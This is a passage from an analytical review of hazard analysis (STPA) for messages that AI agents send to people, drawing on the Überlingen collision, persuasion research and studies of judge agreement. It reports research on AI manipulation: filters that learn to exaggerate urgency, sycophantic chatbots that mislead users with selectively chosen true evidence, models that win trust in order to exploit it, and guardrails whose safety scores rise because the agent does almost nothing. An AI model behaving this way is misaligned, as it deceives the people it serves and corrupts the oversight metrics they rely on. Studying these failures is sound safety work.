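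Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a filter modelled on Llama Guard, a safety classifier, which they trained to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. This filter had the lowest failure rate, because it could halt the simulation, but it didn't help the car reach the goal any more often. Adding a fallback policy hardly helped, since the filter usually detected danger too late for the car to steer away. This is good evidence for predicting more than one step ahead, at least where stopping isn't an option.

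In a second test, the agent had to bring a shopping cart under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, but eight carts are too few to show whether one performs better.

The third test most resembles the pump email. ReGuard gave written advice to a driver, played by another language model, whenever it judged the driver's intended action unsafe. In one version, the driver followed advice only if it seemed particularly urgent.

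| Simulated driver | Reached goal alone | Reached goal with ReGuard | Failed alone | Failed with ReGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

These gains overstate what ReGuard can do unaided, because Pandya and colleagues put the correct steering choice in its prompt. The test therefore measured how well it could phrase the advice. The driver was a language model rather than a person. The filter also needed a reliable simulator to learn from, and few workplaces have one that models their staff.

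Judging a message only by where it leads also doesn't rule out deception. For the driver who wanted urgency, the filter learned to stress the danger of the obstacle and put the recommended action in capitals. This was a fair warning because the obstacle was real, but the training scored only where the car ended up, so an exaggeration that worked would have scored just as well. By the same standard, a lie that keeps a damaged pump switched off is a safe message. A utility that cares about honesty would have to add false beliefs to the failure set or check the content of messages separately.

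### When no single message is at fault

An analyst who examines messages one at a time can miss harm that comes from the rule for choosing them. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants every verdict to be just. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

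The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which tests to order and which witnesses to call. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose, and the law requires a full and honest report of the result. The best investigation for the prosecutor always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Defendant | Report points to guilt | Report points to innocence |
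| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |

When a report points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough for the judge to convict, so 60 of the 100 defendants are convicted, and 30 of those 60 are innocent. A perfect investigation would have led to 30 convictions, and no investigation to none. The reports have changed 60 verdicts, but the judge still reaches only 70 correct ones, the same number as by acquitting everybody.

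Each report passes the content guidewords because the judge correctly puts the chance of guilt at 50%, and the prosecutor hides no findings and applies no pressure. The 30 reports that lead to wrongful convictions would fail a stricter test, which compares the message with everything the sender could have found out. But those reports are identical to the 30 about guilty defendants, so rewording them wouldn't help, and the prosecutor would have to change the investigation.

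*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) considers the same courtroom without a binding investigation rule, so the prosecutor can say anything. The judge then ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. A report pointing to guilt therefore has no effect, although it leads to a conviction when the rule is binding.

An AI agent that sends thousands of messages follows some rule for choosing them, even if nobody wrote it down. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence and mentions one. An impartial chatbot chooses which piece to mention at random, while a sycophantic one chooses the piece that best supports the user's latest opinion.

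Even when the chatbot could mention only true evidence, sycophancy made simulated users more likely to become 99% certain of the wrong answer. The increase was significant even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Warning users about sycophancy reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A chatbot that selected true evidence was more dangerous to warned users than one that fabricated evidence, probably because the selection was harder to detect. The simulation can't show how often real users are misled this way.

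A series of messages can also do harm without favouring either side. Suppose the pump is running normally and the maintenance agent emails the engineer every morning: "Vibration 3.1 mm/s, limit 4.5, no repairs outstanding." At first the engineer checks each reading with a handheld meter. The email always matches the meter, so after a few months the engineer stops checking.

Suppose the sensor develops a fault and reads too low on one day in 500, and the handheld meter would reveal nine out of ten such faults. While the engineer checks daily, a fault slips through once in

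500 × 10 = 5,000 days,

or about 14 years. Once the engineer stops, a fault slips through every 500 days, or about 16 months. The agent's email on the day of the fault is wrong, but the accurate emails before it removed the safeguard. None of them is any worse than the others, and each gave the engineer everything needed that morning.

Honesty can have the same effect. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), language models play a version of the prosecutor game, and the prosecutor gains the judge's trust by admitting when a defendant is clearly innocent. The prosecutor exploits that trust in later accusations. A maintenance agent that gave two correct warnings could win the engineer's trust just as effectively without intending to exploit it.

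*CompanionSafe* (2026), which presents a guardrail for companion chatbots, traces every unsafe conversation to its first offending reply. It trains the guardrail to treat the conversation as safe up to the reply before, and discards everything afterwards. This suits conversations in which one reply crosses a line, but the hundredth morning email is the same as the first, so a filter that looks for a bad message would find none.

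Bajcsy and Fisac's model handles the example by including the engineer's checking habit in h. The filter would let the morning emails through until the habit was nearly gone, then send one asking the engineer to take a reading by hand. An analyst can treat the habit as part of the context without building a filter: "The maintenance agent provides an all-clear email with no request for a manual reading while the engineer has not checked the pump for 30 days [H-1]." This is a valid STPA entry, so the four standard types can record harm from a sequence of messages, provided the analyst thinks to ask how earlier messages have changed the reader.

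### Planning several replies ahead

Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, apply the same reasoning to people who become dependent on a chatbot. They divide the relationship into five stages, from using the chatbot as a tool to letting it replace human relationships, and treat only the last as harmful. The chatbot can't observe the stage directly, so it estimates the stage from cues, such as the user attributing feelings to the chatbot. It then chooses one of five kinds of reply, from encouraging companionship to directing the user towards other people.

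The system allows a kind of reply only if some plan that starts with it keeps the risk of reaching the harmful stage over the next eight turns within a set tolerance. The same plan must do this under each of three models of how the user might react. Among the allowed kinds of reply, the system picks the one that leaves open the most ways to continue safely and usefully.

In simulated 30-turn conversations, a chatbot that always gave the most helpful reply brought 99.8% of users to the harmful stage. How much planning improved on simpler filters depended on how easily later replies could undo the damage. When protective replies worked well, 2.7% of users reached the harmful stage under both a planner that looked two turns ahead and a filter that used only the latest message. When protective replies worked less well, 0.7% reached it under a planner that looked seven turns ahead with a 10% tolerance,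 compared with 30.3% under a filter that used the conversation history but looked only one turn ahead. The replies in these last two cases were about equally helpful.

The test favoured the planner because the simulated users followed the same kind of model that the planner assumed. Even so, in the easier setting, the two-turn planner's best guess about the user's stage was wrong in 44% of turns. Picano and Niyato say the method still needs testing on records of real, long-running conversations.

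### Predicting what the reader will do

All of these methods replace a list of dangerous content with a model of the reader, so their quality depends on that model. Bajcsy and Fisac write that an AI should maintain safety for "any conceivable human behavior". Taken literally, this forbids almost everything, because an engineer could conceivably restart the pump after the clearest possible warning, or after no email at all. The safe set would be empty, and the filter would always intervene.

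They anticipate this problem and reply that designers should bound the behaviour they guard against. Aviation engineers analysing collision avoidance, for example, assume limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack, and guarantee safety only within those limits. For people, the bound is the set of actions that the AI treats as possible, given its information about the person and the situation. Designers can make this set as wide or narrow as they like. It might exclude harmful actions that a person takes while aware of the consequences.

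This works well for a clear warning. If an engineer has read "The limit is 4.5 mm/s, so the pump must stay off", restarting the pump is outside the bound, so the filter lets the warning through. An engineer who has read only "Vibration is down 20% since yesterday" may not know that a restart is dangerous, so the restart is inside the bound and the filter stops the email.

But somebody still has to decide what a message makes its reader aware of. The email that called the pump "settling down" while giving the correct limit is still as hard to judge. The suggested exclusion also fails for pressure. An engineer who restarts the pump under threat of blame knows that the bearing is damaged, so the bound would exclude the restart as reckless and the filter would let the threatening email through. Designers would have to widen the bound to include people who knowingly do the wrong thing under pressure.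 They would then have to decide which messages put a reader under that pressure, which is the same question the "pressuring" guideword raised.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) offers another way to avoid forbidding everything, which is to compare the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent. A separate predictor estimates both, and the system withholds the answer if answering raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. Suppose the engineer would restart the pump with probability 0.3 without an email and 0.5 after reading one. The increase is

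ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.85.

An engineer who would restart the pump whatever the agent wrote adds nothing to this figure. A clear warning would make the figure negative, so the system would send it. The comparison solves the problem of the empty safe set, but it requires probabilities for a person's behaviour, whereas Bajcsy and Fisac need only a list of what the person might do.

They suggest that a language model could generate that list by simulating varied human responses. Research on simulated users casts doubt on this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models were more uniform and cooperative than the people, and pushed back less often when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the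 United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for a similar comparison on shopping tasks. The simulated users represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least accurately.

Uniformity in the simulated responses is especially harmful in a worst-case analysis, because the filter can guard only against responses in its set. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that their method should suit people who are rare in the training data, since it gives unlikely responses the same weight as likely ones. This holds only for responses in the set. If the simulator never generates a hurried engineer who skips the second sentence, the filter doesn't protect that engineer. They also concede that learned filters will probably provide only statistical assurances for now, which don't rule out rare disasters.

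Accurate predictions would not settle how to judge a message either. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails that forecast the consequences of an agent's actions and block actions that look dangerous. On digital office tasks, blocking raised the safety scores of all four models tested by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but three of them completed fewer tasks, and the agents used about six times as many tokens. Results on simulated household tasks were mixed, and risk forecasts generally became less reliable beyond the next step.

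The researchers then inverted the forecasts for one model. Its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a better safety score is weak evidence that a guardrail can predict outcomes. A maintenance agent could improve its record in the same way by rarely writing to the engineer.

These tests involved software and simulated homes, which are probably easier to predict than people. The water utility has to predict fairly little, because it knows its duty engineers and the few things they can do with a stopped pump. The developers of a public chatbot don't know who will read a message or what that person will do next.

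## Whether a message to a person is a command, advice or feedback

In STPA's third step, analysts look for unsafe cases only among control actions. If they class the maintenance agent's email as feedback, they don't check it against the four types of unsafe control action or the content guidewords added under "provided".

The flight-test guide treats speech as a kind of control action, and in Bajcsy and Fisac's model everything an AI says is a move in a game. Leveson and Thomas define control more narrowly, and many of an agent's messages do not meet their tests for a command.

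### The tests for control

An arrow in a control structure can stand for a control action, feedback or other information. To identify control actions, Leveson and Thomas look at purpose, supervision and authority. A controller acts to achieve a goal. It usually monitors whatever it controls and steps in when necessary. It also has authority, as air traffic control has over pilots.

A message can influence its recipient without being a control action. A high-temperature signal may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the signal is still feedback. A pilot's declaration of an emergency is also feedback, although air traffic control has to respond to it. Control also doesn't require obedience, so an instruction from the ground counts as a control action even though pilots can disobey it when safety requires it.

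Suppose the maintenance agent can also assign inspection jobs to technicians. The tests then give these results for three of its messages:

| Message | Sent to achieve a goal? | Supervises the reader? | Authority over the reader? | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status report to the duty engineer | Perhaps | No | No | Feedback |
| Inspection job for a technician | Yes | Usually | Yes | Control action |
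| Advice to the duty engineer to keep the pump off | Yes | No | No | Disputed |

The agent's advice could be classed as feedback, because the engineer supervises the agent and can ignore the advice. But the agent gives it to protect the pump, and may know more about the bearing than the engineer does. The engineer's freedom to ignore the advice doesn't settle the question, since people can ignore commands too.

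The first row includes "perhaps" because a language model writing a status report, unlike a vibration sensor, chooses which facts to include and how to phrase them, and may do so to bring about a particular decision. Such a report has a purpose, as a command does, but without a command's authority.

### What a wrong label costs

Leveson and Thomas aren't very worried about wrong labels, because they expect the fourth step to find any missing or late message that the third step overlooks. Their reasoning is convincing within limits, and it also applies to false information. Suppose the agent sends no email, sends one after the restart, or gives the vibration as 4.1 mm/s instead of 7.1. An analyst who starts from the engineer's mistaken restart and asks what was wrong with the engineer's information will find any of these three problems.

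Pressure is harder to find this way, because nothing is missing, late or false in the email that threatens to report the engineer for leaving the pump off. *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025), a workshop presentation on electronic health records, reproduces Thomas's diagram of what can go wrong around a control loop. The diagram's prompts about information cover what is missing, wrong, inaccurate or delayed. One of them, "unsafe or missing feedback", is broad enough to include a threat but unlikely to make an analyst think of one.

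The analyst might still find the threat through Thomas's first class of scenario, unsafe action despite adequate information. Kim uses this class to explain why a hospital's IT team might fail to update the rule behind an alert, for example because it is under orders to freeze all changes or has too much other work. Fear of blame would be a similar explanation. But because the class assumes that the information was adequate, an analyst using it would tend to examine the engineer's workload or training rather than the agent's email.

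Calling the email a command helps only partly, because the word "provided" doesn't refer to pressure either. The label does make the analyst ask when sending the email would be dangerous, and the answer becomes a rule for the agent. It also adds one of Leveson and Thomas's four reasons for unsafe control, an unsafe command from another controller, but that reason applies only if the analyst has drawn the agent as a controller. Leveson and Thomas's reassurance therefore holds for missing, late and false messages but is doubtful for pressure, where specifically prompting the analyst to consider it probably matters more than either label.

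### Opposite instructions at Überlingen

For decades, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has tracked nearby aircraft by radio and given pilots spoken advice. At high altitude, it announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it announces a manoeuvre, which pilots call a resolution advisory. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots then have to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

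Such an advisory is as hard to classify as the maintenance agent's advice. TCAS has a goal, recalculates the danger every second and calls for a steeper climb or descent if the first advisory isn't working. But the pilots have final authority over their aircraft.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

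| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich instructs the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS announces "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the TCAS advisory, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
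| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS announces "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, both still descending |

The controller didn't know that TCAS had contradicted him, because the aircraft did not send its advisories to the ground automatically.

The rules and manuals were inconsistent about what an advisory was. International procedures said that TCAS provided "information" to assist pilots, and left them free to use their best judgement. The manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual described following the controller's instructions as the most important way to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator based its training on an American circular that told pilots to respond to an advisory immediately.

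The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of the accident, concludes that each crew followed the procedures it had learned. This looks too simple given the BFU's finding that the Tupolev's manual also prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory. But the BFU lists the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident. It also criticised a German regulation for calling TCAS advisories recommendations, arguing that the only acceptable response for pilots is to follow them. The BFU itself calls the spoken advisory an "aural command".

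Later guidance was clearer. IFALPA's *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a leaflet from the international federation of pilots' associations, tells pilots to follow an advisory even if it contradicts air traffic control. The authority of a machine's advice therefore depends partly on what people decide. The water utility could require the engineer to keep the pump off whenever the agent advises it, or state that the engineer may overrule the agent. Until it decides, two engineers on the same rota may treat the same email differently.

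In this case, the label could have affected what an analyst found. Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing a control structure can reveal where several controllers might send conflicting commands to the same recipient, and Thomas's diagram has a prompt for conflicting control actions. But if an analyst had taken "information" and "backup" literally, they would have drawn the controller as the only source of commands, and the diagram would have shown no conflict. This is easier to see after the accident, and a careful analyst might still have asked what a crew would do if its instruments contradicted its orders.

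The controller's radio calls also show that a single message may need more than one label. In his second call he repeated the instruction to descend, which was a control action. He then said the other aircraft was at the Tupolev's two o'clock position when it was at ten o'clock, an error that a checklist for feedback would catch.

His calls also conveyed urgency, though the BFU is inconsistent about how much. It finds that the wording of his first call was too weak for the danger, but later says that his words and tone conveyed considerable urgency, and partly explains the captain's decision that way. The danger was real, so the urgency wasn't pressure in the sense of the guideword, but a checklist for missing, late or wrong information would not cover it.

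### From "adjust vertical speed" to "level off"

Pilots sometimes responded incorrectly to another TCAS advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", even though it was correct and came at the right time. It always meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, but some climbed or descended faster. According to IFALPA, analysts found as many as 23 incorrect responses a year. This was the most common advisory, and the only one whose spoken words did not make the required manoeuvre clear. The required vertical speed, which could be 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute, appeared only on the instruments.

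*Misinterpretation of ACAS Resolution Advisory (RA) Aural Annunciation Messages* (2009), a bulletin from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), reports that pilots had misinterpreted both the announcement and the display, and that some of these errors led to serious incidents. It reminds crews to check the display every time. The lasting solution was a new version of TCAS that announces "level off, level off".

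An analyst would probably have found this problem under either label. In the fourth step, the analyst would consider how a recipient might fail to carry out a safe command properly if the advisory is a command, or how a pilot might misinterpret correct information if it is feedback. Either question leads the analyst to examine the advisory's wording, though neither suggests how to improve it.

The new advisory also changed the manoeuvre, because pilots now always have to level off completely. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator*, tested the new version on about 8.4 million simulated encounters, many designed to push TCAS to its limits. The "level off" change prevented 60 near-collisions and caused 17. These figures don't measure the effect of the wording, since the simulated pilots either followed an advisory or ignored it,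 and none misheard one. The evidence that the old wording confused people comes from real flights, and the main argument for the new wording is that it is much plainer.

The same version of TCAS can also reverse one crew's advisory more readily than before if the other crew ignores theirs. In encounters where one pilot ignored TCAS, the new version as a whole prevented 648 near-collisions and caused 40. The designers had stopped relying on pilots to obey, which fits Leveson and Thomas's view that an instruction is still a command even if nobody follows it.

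### Messages between equals

Leveson and Thomas draw messages between parties with no authority over each other as horizontal arrows and class them as other information. At Überlingen, the controller and the Tupolev's crew were on the same frequency and could both have heard the Boeing crew's radio report. It was feedback for the controller, but for the Tupolev's crew it was information from an equal, and they could have learned from it that both aircraft were descending. They didn't react, either because the transmission was hard to make out or because they were under too much stress to take it in.

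The label therefore depends on the reader as well as the message. If an agent sends one email to its supervisor, a technician and another agent, the email may be feedback to the supervisor, a command to the technician and other information to the second agent.

In *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, a 2017 doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, Johnson argues that safety analysis methods give too little guidance on how interdependent decision-makers coordinate. Johnson's extension of STPA, called STPA-Coordination, adds steps and gives the analyst four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination to examine. In a case study on flying unmanned aircraft alongside other military and civil traffic, it provided insights that the official hazard analysis had not. The official analysis used a different method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the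 extension adds to ordinary STPA. Still, the need for an extension suggests that the later steps of ordinary STPA don't reliably catch every problem with messages between equals.

*Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, *Safety Science*, 2025) applies the extension to people working with autonomous systems. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applies it to a Norwegian certification programme for drone missions. Observers there saw confusion over roles, as well as mismatched intentions between the operators and the autonomous agents. This confusion over roles is an example of the labelling problem, because people who don't know who is in charge can't tell an instruction from a suggestion.

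### Alerts to clinicians

Hospital software sends doctors alerts, such as a reminder that a patient on a certain drug is due for a blood test. In Kim's control structure, the software sends these alerts to clinicians along with patient status and history, and clinicians send orders and notes back. The alerts therefore appear to count as feedback, and the published table of unsafe control actions has no entry for the software sending an alert.

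The table does cover the hospital IT team that sets up the alerts. The team might omit an alert that patients need, create one for an unnecessary test, or create one too late after the system has been down. It might also enter the wrong dose or timing when it updates the rule behind an alert. The analyst can therefore deal with much of an alert's content by treating the alert's design as the control action, however the alert itself is labelled.

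This works because people decide in advance what each alert will say and when it will appear. When an AI agent writes its own messages, nobody has decided this for the particular email the engineer receives. The developers' choice of model and instructions is a control action, but it only indirectly influences the sentence that omits the vibration limit.

Kim also notes that when no alert appears, the IT team may assume the rule is working, even though a changed drug code may have disabled it. An analyst would catch this problem with either label, since both lead to the question of what happens if the message never comes.

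### Comparing the two labels

Leveson and Thomas support their claim about mislabelling with an example, which isn't enough to settle the matter. A better test would be to have several teams complete all four steps of the analysis for the same AI agent, with half of them drawing its messages to people as control actions and the other half as feedback. Each label would need several teams because two teams would probably produce somewhat different analyses even with identical diagrams.

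Before the analysis, the organisers would list plausible ways the agent's messages could be dangerous. The list should include messages that are missing, late or false, and messages that mislead with true statements, apply pressure or reveal private information. The organisers would then count how many of these each team found, and record whether the team proposed changing the agent or something on the reader's side.

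If Leveson and Thomas are right, both groups will find mostly the same dangers, but at different steps. The feedback teams will probably do just as well on late, missing and false messages. They are more likely to miss a leaked diagnosis, since the colleague who reads it does nothing dangerous. Either group might do better on threats. If both groups miss them equally often, analysts should worry less about labels and more about what their prompts leave out.

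## Whether analysts can apply the content guidewords consistently

A guideword makes an analysis systematic only if different people find much the same hazards with it. If two analysts apply the content guideword "pressuring" to the same agent and find different hazards, the word has helped each of them think of some, but neither can claim to have covered the hazards of pressuring.

Analysts have to imagine dangerous messages before the agent writes them, and they may imagine different ones. They may also disagree about whether a particular message fits a guideword. A company whose agent sends thousands of messages a day would want software to make that judgement, and its judgements might differ from people's. "Misleading", "withholding" and "pressuring" are new as a set, so the evidence on consistency comes from related methods and similar labels.

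### Whether analysts produce the same list

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) defines repeatability as whether different analysts get the same results when they apply the same method to the same system. The paper doesn't test this, but it identifies one reason results vary, which is that analysts draw different control structures and every later step of STPA depends on that structure. It suggests that results are more repeatable when analysts follow fixed steps for drawing the structure and every analysis must consider a minimum set of entries.

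Some of the most detailed figures come from accident analysis. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) examines three methods, including Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), which uses control structures like STPA's to explain past accidents. Thirty people who work in safety or related fields, most of them new to CAST, took a short training session and then spent an hour analysing a fatal 2018 collision between an automated Uber car and a pedestrian in Arizona. The researchers gave them a finished control structure and 17 contributory factors, and asked them to assign each factor to a link in the structure and choose a type of failure from a list. The participants repeated the exercise four weeks later.

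The researchers compared ten of the analysts with one another. For a typical pair, 57% of one analyst's answers matched the other's, below the 80% that the researchers considered acceptable. After four weeks, analysts repeated an average of 66% of their own assignments but only 43% of their own failure types.

This is discouraging, since choosing a failure type from a list is much like choosing between "misleading" and "withholding". Hazard analysts also have a harder task, because they must identify the factors themselves. More practice might help. The same paper describes an earlier comparison of four analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, in which CAST analyses overlapped by 65%.

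Studies that compare methods often can't measure agreement between analysts. McCormack, Read and Hulme, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, found that STPA matched a benchmark analysis better than three other methods did. But a different analyst applied each method, so the result may partly reflect differences between the analysts. Guiochet also had one analyst for each of his three robot projects, so his figures don't show whether a second analyst would have found the same deviations.

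### Whether people agree about a given message

Researchers usually measure agreement between judges with kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance. For two judges, Cohen's kappa is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Po is the share of items on which the judges agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree if each judge used each label the same number of times but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

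Suppose two analysts read 100 emails from the maintenance agent, and each marks 30 as pressuring. They both mark 20 of the emails and both pass 60, so they agree on 80. By chance, they would both mark 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and both pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes 58%. Kappa is then

(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

Now suppose they understand "withholding" so broadly that each marks 90 of the emails, 80 of them the same. They again agree on 80 emails, but chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is

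(0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11.

A guideword that seems to fit nearly every message will therefore score badly even when analysts mostly agree. The low score is partly justified, because such a word does little to help analysts tell dangerous messages from harmless ones.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger groups by averaging the share of pairs of judges who agree. If four of five judges choose the same label, for example, six of the ten possible pairs agree.

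For *MentalManip* (2024), 17 college students judged whether dialogues contained mental manipulation. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.60, which the researchers had expected because they consider the judgement very subjective. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five people labelled conversations as not manipulative or with one or more of 11 methods of manipulation. Kappa was 0.43, but this figure is approximate because the formula assumes one label per judge. People may agree more easily on whether something is manipulative than on what kind of manipulation it is, although the two datasets also differ in other ways. Disagreement about the kind does little harm in a hazard table, because analysts who record the same danger under different guidewords have both found it.

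Agreement also varies widely between labels. Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, had a language model act as a writing assistant in 24 sessions and looked for five behaviours that might stifle a writer. The three researchers judged every session. Kappa was 0.63 for tone policing (softening strong emotion) but only 0.11 for sycophancy. By majority vote, 22 of the 24 sessions were sycophantic, so the low score partly reflects the same problem as the "withholding" example. The researchers also disagreed about how much agreeableness was excessive.

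Discussion can make judges more consistent. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), annotators checked the websites of companies that sell personal data for dark patterns, design tricks that steer people into choices they didn't intend. They wrote down a reason for each label. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52 at first. After they discussed their disagreements and clarified the borderline cases, it rose to 0.74 on a second set.

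This is the most encouraging result for the content guidewords. The water utility's analysts could keep a file of settled cases, noting, for example, that "The reservoir will be empty by nine" is not pressuring if it is true. But I expect analysts at another utility would need the same file, because they might settle the cases differently without it.

### Whether software can make the judgement

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 660 prompts to each of 14 chatbots and used three language models as judges to check all 9,240 replies for six dark patterns. Three people labelled 1,680 of the examples for comparison. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the three judge models.

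| Dark pattern | What the judge looks for | Raw agreement with people | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful generation | Content that could harm the user or society | 95–99% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Anthropomorphization | A chatbot presenting itself as a person | 83–91% | 0.64–0.75 |
| User retention | Attempts to foster a friendship with the user | 81–88% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Sycophancy | Untruths that reinforce the user's views | 89–95% | 0.27–0.73 |
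| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 79–88% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sneaking | A changed meaning in a summary or rewrite | 72–78% | 0.42–0.56 |

The judges matched people almost perfectly on harmful content, such as an essay in favour of starvation diets. They did much worse on sneaking, the closest of the six to "misleading". The published figures imply that people found sneaking in about half of the texts, while GPT-4o flagged it in about three quarters. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged too few texts as sycophantic. It agreed with people on 89% of the texts, but flagged only 35% of those that people had marked as sycophantic.

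Kran and colleagues provide a rough comparison of how well judges agree about false statements and about pressure. For two of the three judges, kappa was lower for sycophancy, which the paper defines by untruth, than for user retention, the category nearest to pressure. One might expect judges to agree more about false statements than about pressure or omissions, because they can check whether a statement is false. None of the six categories covers omissions.

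Consistency may depend more on how much a judge has to know. A judge can see the threat to report an engineer for leaving the pump off just by reading the email. The judge needs the maintenance record to see that "The night shift dealt with the pump" is misleading, and has to know both the missing fact and the decision it bears on to see that an email withholds something. "Pressuring" could therefore be the easiest of the three guidewords to apply from the text alone, and "withholding" the hardest.

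Consistency also depends on definitions. Kran and colleagues found sycophancy in 13% of conversations, while Li and colleagues found it in 92% of theirs. The studies used different chatbots and prompts, but they also defined sycophancy differently. Li and colleagues counted excessive praise and agreement, even when the chatbot said nothing untrue. Two analysts given the word "misleading" without a definition could disagree just as much.

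The judge models in *DarkBench* are now old, and current ones are probably better at following a definition. But if people disagree about which changes of wording change the meaning, a better model can't settle the question. Judges may also favour models from their own family. Gemini rated replies from its own family as less brand-biased than the other two judges did, so the utility would be wise to use a judge from a different developer than the agent's.

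Simpler software always gives the same answer for the same text, but that answer can be wrong. Tetteh and colleagues used a keyword scanner to check whether STPA analyses covered 29 safety principles, and compared it with GPT-4o as a judge. Kappa between the two was only 0.39, and GPT-4o sometimes made up evidence. The scanner wrongly credited an analysis of a car's emergency brakes with covering a principle about holding back unchecked reports, because the analysis mentioned failures that people had reported before a release.

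### Language models that draft the table

A language model can also write the STPA table in place of the analyst. With the tool that Tetteh and colleagues built, the number of unsafe control actions depended far more on the choice of model than on the random seed. Claude Sonnet 4 produced about four times as many as GPT-4o for the same three systems: an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. When four of the five models were run again with different seeds, their counts usually varied by no more than 12%.

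Analyses can produce similar numbers of unsafe control actions and still differ in content. In another test, the tool analysed its own design three times under each of several sets of instructions. Without any guiding principles, the number of unsafe control actions varied by about 18% between runs. With the fullest set, it varied by only 2.4%, but kappa for whether the same principles appeared in every run was lower, at 0.54 rather than 0.75. Three runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to assume that more guidance will make analysts find the same things.

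Even telling whether two lists agree is hard. "The email omits the vibration limit" and "The message leaves out the allowed maximum" describe the same hazard but share no important words. When Tetteh and colleagues matched entries by meaning instead of shared words, the measured overlap between models rose by 43 to 61 percentage points.

A more specific prompt can also narrow the search. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT for the unsafe versions of 38 commands in a system that manages electricity demand. A prompt that named STPA's types of unsafe control action and the parts of an entry raised the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points over a plain question, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per command than a general-purpose prompt. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, so the figures may not hold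 for current models. The content guidewords might similarly lead an analyst who is looking for pressure to miss leaked diagnoses.

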